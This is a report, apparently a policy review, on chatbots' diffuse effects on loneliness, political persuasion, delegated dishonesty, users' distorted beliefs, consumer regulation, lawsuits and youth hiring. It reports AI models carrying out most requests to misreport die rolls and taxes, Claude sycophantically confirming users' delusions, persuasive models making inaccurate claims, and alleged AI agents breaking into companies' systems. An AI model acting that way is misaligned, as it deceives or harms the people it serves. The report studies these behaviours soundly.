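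In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that neither the type of chatbot nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. In the first version, they had reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. This comparison can mislead because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who types for six minutes a day may therefore be keener on chatbots, or lonelier, than someone who talks for six minutes.

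People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, less social and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But the researchers assigned the type of chatbot, not the amount of use, so heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not remove that effect.

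Across the whole group, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Most participants showed little sign of dependence, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. The participants' average age was 40 and 72% had never used a companion app, so the results may not apply to teenagers or to people who seek out an artificial friend.

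Other experiments have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants used a chatbot daily for a week and felt less lonely after each session than before it. On most days they also felt less lonely than a control group. They had expected less benefit than they got, which makes it less likely that they were just reporting what they expected to feel. However, loneliness also fell in the control group, so taking part in a study may explain some of the improvement. The analysis also left out people who did not complete all seven days, some of whom may have stopped because the chatbot did not help.

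The benefit from single sessions and the poor outcomes among heavy users could both be effects of chatbot use. Talking to a chatbot might relieve someone's loneliness for an evening, but doing so every evening for a year might leave them with fewer friends. A one-week study can detect only the relief. To test for the slower harm, researchers would have to assign people to heavier, lighter or no chatbot use for many months.

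### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is stronger because researchers can measure an opinion before and after a conversation and compare the change with a control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

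The models moved opinions by about nine points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

In these experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, although many people worry that AI will persuade them by tailoring arguments to their personality. Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence helped more, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it also made the models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a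 by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

Persuasion also doesn't require a frontier model. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching a much larger GPT-4o model from August 2024. Training the small model had taken less than a tenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so rules based on computing power would not cover it.

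Much of the effect fades. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on participants remained, so a nine-point change would shrink to less than four points. Whether this matters for a whole country depends mostly on how many people have such conversations. If one adult in a hundred had one, average opinion would differ by only about 0.04 points a month later. If half of all adults did, the difference would be almost two points, which could matter in a close referendum.

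Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would spend nine minutes in a dense political argument with a chatbot unless they were paid. But people already ask chatbots ordinary questions about politics, and a model could influence them through the facts it selects. These experiments don't measure that influence, because every model had instructions to persuade.

A change of opinion is also a poor predictor of what someone will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked to an AI about a real petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than a control group. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Learning new information was associated with a change of opinion but had little connection with signing. A test that measures only attitudes could therefore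 miss the chatbots that are best at getting people to act.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more. AI also did better in a further experiment on donating real money to charity. A campaign could run thousands of chatbot conversations at once, without being limited by how many canvassers it can hire.

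Chatbots' ability to persuade can also do good. In a study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), which Cheng and colleagues cite, conversations with AI lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Whether persuasion does harm depends on whether the claims are true and on who chose the goal.

### Dishonesty by delegation

Many people who could gain by lying don't do it, partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Handing a task to a machine can make lying easier. A manager who tells an AI system to "maximise revenue" may get a misleading advertisement that they half expected but never asked for.

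*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by overstating the rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

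| How participants reported the rolls | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Honesty fell most when participants could be vaguest about what they wanted. In a second experiment, people chose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved in much the same way, so the effect does not seem to depend on forcing people to use the program.

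The options offered may explain some of the difference. Only one of the dial's seven settings was fully honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would have stayed honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the share observed. A participant who chose a middle setting because it looked like a reasonable compromise also counted as a partial cheat, whereas people who reported the numbers themselves were not offered such a compromise. The result is still relevant because real software also offers vague goals, but the dial may have prompted some of the cheating as well as making it more comfortable.

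Most people now give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, and the results were different when participants did the same. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the same game, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people to. In another experiment, participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They told machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%. That gap is small, but Köbis and colleagues point out that a two-point fall in tax compliance across a country would be costly.

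The larger difference was in how often humans and AI models carried out dishonest requests. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The four AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% of such requests in the tax experiment and 95% in the die game. So even if people ask machines to cheat no more often than they ask colleagues, more cheating will follow, because colleagues refuse more often.

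Developers can reduce this, but general reminders about honesty did little to stop the three newer models in the die game. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. It would be hard to write such a ban for every task people might delegate. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may refuse more often.

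The stakes were also tiny, with a maximum of 60 cents in the die game. People might be more careful with a real tax return, where they could be caught, or more tempted by the larger sums. After both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. If people felt the same about their expenses and tax forms, that would limit the problem. The study did not test whether delegating makes people less honest when they go back to doing the work themselves.

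### What happens in real conversations

Experiments can show that a chatbot can change people, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Claude from one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. AI models read and rated the conversations, so the researchers did not have to look at private messages.

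The models screened conversations for three kinds of risk to the user. Claude could distort someone's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming their suspicion that the government was spying on them. It could also replace their own judgement of right and wrong, or take over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, for replaced moral judgement in about one in 2,100, and for Claude taking over personal decisions in about one in 6,000.

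About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sycophancy was the most common way Claude could distort beliefs. In some conversations, it repeatedly agreed, with words such as "CONFIRMED", as users built up stories of being followed or of having a divine mission.

Users often looked for this, asking Claude what to do or to write a message for them, and usually accepted the answer without much argument. Anthropic concludes that making models less sycophantic would not be enough by itself. Users also rated these conversations more positively than average. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but stayed high when people had adopted a false belief and acted on it, so a developer relying on ratings would get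 no warning of the false-belief cases.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say whether the model, its users or their reasons for giving feedback had changed.

### From a rate to a number of cases

A rate of one in 1,300 still amounts to many conversations because chatbots are so widely used. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI. If a billion people each had one conversation a day, and Claude's rate applied to all of them, there would be about 760,000 such conversations a day, or about 277 million a year.

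That is a count of conversations, and the number of people could be far smaller if the same users have them repeatedly.

| How the 277 million conversations are spread | People affected in a year |
|---|---|
| The same people have one every day | 760,000 |
| The same people have one a week | 5.3 million |
| The same people have one a month | 23 million |
| They occur at random among all users | 242 million |

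The first two rows describe a serious problem for a small group, which a developer might address by recognising those users and responding differently to them. The last row describes something that happens about once a year to a quarter of all users, most of whom might hardly notice. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations one at a time, so their data can't show which row is most accurate. They found that the risk is higher among vulnerable and dependent users, which suggests that the conversations are concentrated in a smaller group.

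The rate is also uncertain. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, but that would include a moderate case wrongly rated as severe. Moderate potential to distort beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential, so if the AI had wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total. The rate could also be too low, since the first round of screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

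Claude's users may not resemble everyone else, either. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where the risk is close to zero. The rate could be much higher for a companion app or a chatbot that people mostly ask about their relationships.

"Potential" only means that a conversation could mislead someone. The user may ignore the answer or be writing a novel, so even an exact count would not measure harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief and found them in 0.048% of conversations, which would be 480,000 out of a billion conversations a day. They consider this a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice often don't come back to say so.

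But those 480,000 cases lack a comparison with what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who believes that their neighbours are spying on them may have believed it for years, and might have found people online who agreed. The chatbot may have strengthened the belief, made no difference, or kept the person from doing something worse. The count also excludes conversations in which a chatbot talked somebody out of a false belief, so it can't show whether chatbots leave people better or worse informed overall.

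Anthropic suggests filling these gaps with interviews with users, studies that follow them across many conversations, and randomised trials. Delusions are rare, so a trial of chatbot users in general would need many participants. It could be much smaller if it focused on people who already use chatbots heavily for personal advice.

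## Rules for chatbots as consumer products

Governments have tried to protect people who ask a chatbot for advice at home by regulating the product, suing over how a company markets it, or restricting where people can use it.

| Tool | What triggers it | Main duty | Who enforces it | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | A chatbot that can meet users' social needs | Protocol on suicide; break reminders for known minors | Injured users, in court | Self-harm; very long sessions by minors |
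| New York's companion law | A chatbot that simulates a relationship | Protocol on suicide; notices that it is not human | Attorney general | Self-harm; emotional reliance |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Continuing emotional interaction | No inducing of dependence; safety assessment; reminders | Internet regulator and four other bodies | Emotional reliance; sycophancy in companion services |
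| EU ban on manipulative systems | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Keep the system off the market | National authorities or the Commission | Serious distortion of people's decisions |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks to society | Commission | Effects on a whole population |
| Lawsuits | Misleading claims, or injury from a faulty product | Pay, and sometimes change the product | Attorneys general and injured people | Mostly severe injuries |
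| School bans | Students' use of generative AI | Stop using it | School districts | Skills that students never acquire |

Possible design requirements for chatbots range from reminders to take a break, which leave the chatbot's answers as they are, to limits on sycophancy, which change the answers.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

California's SB 243, enacted as *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that companies may still be unsure whether general-purpose chatbots count. Many people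 use ChatGPT for companionship as well as work, so it probably doesn't qualify for the exemption.

An operator must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

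The three-hour threshold is high. A teenager who talked to a companion for two and three-quarter hours every night would spend about 1,000 hours a year doing so without seeing a required break reminder. The duty also applies only if the operator knows the user's age. This protects privacy because nobody has to show identification, but it gives operators a reason not to find out how old their users are.

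SB 243 does not restrict sycophancy. An earlier version, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, and would have extended the three-hour notices to all users. Neither provision is in the enacted law. The Assembly removed a requirement for outside audits (California Legislature, 2025). On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that might prioritise agreeing with them over accuracy or their safety. Newsom objected that its restrictions were so broad that they might stop minors from using such tools at all.

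New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must tell every user, including adults, that they are not communicating with a human (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). They must give this notice when a conversation begins, though they need not do so more than once a day, and repeat it at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The notice need not suggest a break. Only the attorney general can enforce the law (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*). Penalties reach $15,000 a day and go to a suicide prevention fund (Manatt, *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*).

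Alex Bores, who was in the state Assembly when it passed the law, defended the notices in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He argued that people who know they are talking to AI still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the growing attachment. This argument is plausible, but it is not experimental evidence. Even if the notices reduce attachment, experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest they would not reduce the effect of flattery.

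### China's limit on flattery

China released draft rules on human-like AI at the end of 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described them as a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, from controlling content towards a broader range of risks to society. The government published the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the requirements for providers. They must not engage in "excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependency or addiction", damage users' real relationships, or design services to replace real social contact. Children may not have virtual partners or virtual family members, and those under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services.

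Of these rules, the ban on excessive catering comes closest to limiting sycophancy, but it is unclear in translation whether excessive agreement is enough to break the rule or must also make users dependent and damage their relationships. The rules also exclude services without continuing emotional interaction, such as work assistants and tools that answer factual questions. Someone who asks a general assistant whether to apologise to a friend may therefore have no protection, although Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in this kind of advice.

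When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them that they are talking to AI. It must also display the session length after every two hours of continuous use, though it is unclear whether this applies to all users or only those who seem dependent. Providers must assess the safety of a service before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must include how long people use the service, so regulators may see a pattern that would not appear in tests of single replies.

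These protections considerably reduce users' privacy and freedom. A provider can't detect dependence without monitoring how people use the service, and it must collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. If it detects a threat to someone's life, it must notify that contact. This could save a suicidal user but also deter people from confiding in a chatbot about an abusive relative. The same article that restricts flattery also bans content that violates "socialist core values" or incites subversion.

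The highest fine, for violations that harm someone's life or health, is only about $30,000, equal to two days of fines at New York's maximum rate. Regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a stronger threat.

### Manipulation and large platforms in the EU

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever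 is higher.

The ban could well apply to a companion app that deceived depressed users into spending money they could not afford, but it is unlikely to apply to ordinary sycophancy. The law covers systems that distort behaviour even if that is not their objective, but the technique must still be deceptive or purposefully manipulative. A model that learned to agree with people because they rated agreement highly may be neither. Making a user slightly less willing to apologise is also unlikely to count as significant harm. The act's recitals include harm that builds up over time, which could help in a case about one person's growing dependence. It is unclear from the recitals whether very small harms to millions of people can be added together.

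The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, is better suited to small effects because its main duties don't depend on finding a victim. The largest services must assess and reduce their "systemic risks". In the DSA, the term means the harm these services can do to society, including to minors, elections and users' mental well-being, rather than harm from the most capable AI models. They must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

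On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the Digital Services Act's list of the largest services (Stanciuc 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The duties that come with this listing do not apply yet. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

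It is also unsettled how much of ChatGPT the duties will cover. The Commission designated it as a search engine, which the DSA defines as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the search function's 159 million users in the EU are only some of ChatGPT's users there. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether they were right to shout at their sister probably isn't using the search function, although sycophancy is a greater worry there than when someone asks it to look up a candidate's record. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chat could still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess.

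If the Commission accepts that argument, OpenAI would have to consider sycophancy as a risk to well-being and could choose how to reduce that risk, for example by changing how it trains the model or adding break reminders. Outside researchers could then request data to check whether the measure worked. If the Commission rejects the argument, the audits could examine search closely but leave out the conversations in which people are most likely to become dependent.

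### The states' case against OpenAI

In the United States, much of the pressure on chatbot design comes from lawsuits. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was harmful.

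The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They also mention poor tax advice and harm to critical thinking. The states allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

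The suits cover both diffuse effects and behaviour that resembles loss of control, since they include claims about the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes Idaho's claim that OpenAI has created "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued separately in November over safeguards in the development of OpenAI's models.

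In a statement printed in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack. It cited parental controls and break reminders, and called for industry-wide policies. The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before then. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

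The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). A recent case suggests that such suits can change products. In August, Meta settled claims by nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram.

### Why severe injuries are easier to prove

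According to Zweifel-Keegan, the eight suits rest mainly on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. To prove deception, a state generally has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead ordinary consumers about something important to them. It often does not have to prove that the statements injured a particular person, though the rules vary by state.

Someone who sues for their own injury has to prove more. They must usually show that the product had a faulty design or lacked an adequate warning, or that the company was careless. They must also show that this caused an injury that the law compensates. Causation can be especially hard to prove after a suicide because courts have often treated the death as the person's own act, for which others are liable only if they could have foreseen it.

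A company may also argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech rather than a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a companion-chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death.

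Still, a plaintiff in such a case can use the chat logs to show what the user wrote and how the chatbot replied, and can call witnesses to describe how the user changed. The potential damages are also high enough for a lawyer to take the case. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, filed four suits for individuals on the same day the states filed theirs, after a dozen earlier ones.

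A slight change in millions of people leaves no such evidence. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot raises the share of quarrels that end a friendship from 5% to 6%. Five of every six friendships that end would have ended anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused a particular break-up is about 17%. A civil court normally requires more than 50%. If everyone who lost a friend sued with only these statistics as evidence, all of them would lose, including the one in six whose friendship ended because of the chatbot. Courts also don't normally award damages for a lost friendship.

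EU law on compensation has a similar limit. The new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. In technically complex cases, a court can presume that a defect caused the damage if the plaintiff shows this is likely. But psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised, which excludes effects such as a slightly worse temper or a weaker habit of checking facts.

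An attorney general can avoid some of these problems by suing over what the company told the public. Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users about "cognitive decline" and "behavioral addiction" as well as self-harm, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion, even if none of them could prove an injury.

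Florida would still need to show that the risk was real and that OpenAI should have disclosed it, and the evidence for cognitive decline is much weaker than a chat log in a suicide case. Even if Florida won, the chatbot might not change, because a company that loses for advertising its product as safe can comply by changing the advertisement or adding a warning, unless the court or a settlement also requires a new design.

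### School bans

Schools can restrict how a product is used without changing the product itself. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while the Los Angeles moratorium covers all students.

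A ban on students' use of chatbots addresses the risk that children never learn to write or solve problems because a machine does it for them. Where students stop using chatbots, break reminders and limits on sycophancy are unnecessary. However, the ban is much easier to enforce in a classroom than at home, where a pupil may have a phone and an essay to finish.

The evidence does not settle whether a complete ban is better than a narrower rule. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did their work, but neither use helped consistently. These findings give some support for banning tools that supply finished answers, but less for banning tutors that give hints.

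Supporters of a complete ban can reply that teachers cannot easily keep a general chatbot from supplying answers, and that a district can lift a ban later more easily than it can make up for years of missed practice. That argument is strongest for young children, who are still learning to read and write. A ban does more harm to older students, because it also takes help away from those who have nobody at home to explain their mathematics.

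### Break reminders and limits on sycophancy

| Tool | Break reminder | Limit on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Every three hours, for known minors | None |
| New York's companion law | Notice that the chatbot is not human, without advice to take a break | None |
| China's rules | Session length every two hours, at least for users who seem dependent | Ban on excessive catering in companion services |
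| EU ban on manipulation | None | Only for manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
| Digital Services Act | A company may choose it to reduce a risk | A company may choose it to reduce a risk |
| Lawsuits | A court or settlement could require it | A court or settlement could require it |

Lawmakers have good reasons to prefer break reminders, which take a few seconds to read, leave the decision to the user and are easy for a regulator to check. A company accused of doing harm can also point to its reminders, as OpenAI did in its public statement on the lawsuits, whether or not they work. But none of the experiments described earlier tested reminders. In the four-week study by Fang and colleagues, participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, so a reminder after two or three hours would have made no difference to most of them. An operator could test whether reminders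 help heavy users by showing reminders to a random half of them and comparing the two groups' chatbot use over the following months.

There is better evidence that changing a chatbot's answers affects people. In live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, participants apologised more often after critical replies than after sycophantic ones. A regulator could test a model for sycophancy before release without collecting data about its users. An industry-wide rule would also help developers that want to reduce flattery but fear losing users to more agreeable competitors.

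The effect on autonomy is greater, though. An adult may want an agreeable companion, and a government that decides how often a chatbot must disagree is influencing what people read. US courts would probably examine such a rule more strictly than one requiring a factual notice. The counterargument is that users often can't tell when a chatbot is flattering them, so they have not really chosen flattery over honest advice.

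A badly designed limit could also make the advice worse. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a quarrel, and 200 of them were in the wrong. The limit cuts the share of those 200 whom the chatbot supports from 51% to 20%, so 62 fewer people get undeserved support. But if it also makes the chatbot wrongly criticise an extra 10% of the other 800, that adds 80 new mistakes. One of those 80 people could be in an abusive relationship and might apologise to the person who is hurting them. A regulator would therefore have to test models on both users who were in the right and users who were in the wrong, and count both kinds of mistake.

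## Effects on hiring and entry-level work, and the labour policies that respond

Young people who learn to write and calculate without AI still need a first job where they can learn a profession. AI can reduce the number of these jobs without layoffs. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and 15 leave each year. If an AI assistant lets the remaining staff take on some of the work, the firm might hire 10 replacements instead of 15 and shrink to 95 people. The five applicants who would otherwise have been hired would never find out that AI contributed to their rejection.

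Employers have reasons to cut junior posts first. Not hiring someone costs less than dismissing an employee, which can involve severance pay and a dispute. AI is also good at applying knowledge from textbooks and manuals, which is much of what a new graduate offers. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) points out that although AI could replace workers whose tasks it automates, it could also make workers more productive and so raise demand for them.

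### What four studies from 2026 found

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records to look for an effect of AI on young workers. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris, does the same with French hiring records. Statistics Canada published its results in November. The Burning Glass Institute, an American labour-research organisation, published results with RAISE US the same month.

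| Study | What it counts | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employees aged 22 to 25 | More and less exposed occupations | Employment 19% lower than if it had kept pace |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Permanent hires aged 21 to 29 | Most and least exposed occupations | Hires down 28%, against 7.5% |
| Statistics Canada | Hiring of young people | Jobs with more and less exposure to AI | Little evidence that AI is to blame |
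| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | White-collar jobs at all ages | The trend before the pandemic | 1.5 million fewer jobs than the trend predicts |

The American payroll records come from firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-old employees fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the most exposed groups therefore fell by about 19% relative to the others.

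Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. The gap came from reduced hiring, since young people did not leave exposed jobs more often than other jobs. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly had the chatbot Claude do tasks for them.

In France, the gap in hiring between the occupations most and least exposed to AI was 20.8 percentage points for people in their twenties and 3.8 points for an older age group, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in exposed occupations. Young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Firms that used AI intensively had about the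 same total employment as other firms.

The study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US covers the most people but has the weakest basis for comparison. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people never being hired rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause. But the study's comparison is a pre-pandemic trend, which can't show what would have happened without AI because interest rates, remote work and much else also changed.

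### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring hiring in some cases and employment in others. If a company has 100 young employees and cuts its yearly hires from 20 to 16, hiring falls by 20%. But its young workforce shrinks by only 4% in the first year, and not at all if four fewer people leave. A large fall in French hiring can therefore occur without a visible fall in French employment.

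The choice of comparison matters just as much. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports Statistics Canada's main finding, and Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a cause affecting all young workers, such as a weak economy. In France, too, hiring fell even in the least exposed occupations, by 7.5%. AI could explain at most the additional fall in more exposed occupations, unless it also reduced hiring in less exposed ones.

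Researchers also define exposure differently. In France, a language model rated what AI could do in each occupation, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact that the work requires. The American ratings focus on tasks that language models could take over. Lawyers and financial managers are among the less exposed desk jobs in those ratings, though a count of all white-collar jobs would include them.

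Separating AI from other causes of weak hiring is harder. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue against reading the American pattern as an early effect of AI. One alternative explanation is the rise in interest rates, which began eight months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed it. They acknowledge that their sensitivity measure mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of interest rates on office work.

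Remote work is another possible explanation for rising youth unemployment. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research suggesting that employers have less reason to hire young people when staff work from home. One such study, by Lambert and Schindler, found that the link between AI and hiring became much weaker after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as their payroll data allowed and still found a link.

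Their result is more sensitive to education. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. The lower figure is closer to AI's effect if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. But if AI replaces the book knowledge that graduates bring, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

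The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed until mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, and most of that reversal happened before ChatGPT existed.

The payroll records may also exaggerate the national picture because they overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in these records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which could be due to chance. In a shorter account, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the difference between the two sources mainly to education, healthcare and public administration.

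Evidence from other countries is also mixed. An Irish government report found that employers had adjusted to AI mainly through hiring rather than layoffs (described in Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs*). Swedish researchers attributed the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, but found that young people were losing ground to older workers in fields related to AI (Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people to get their first job*, 2026).

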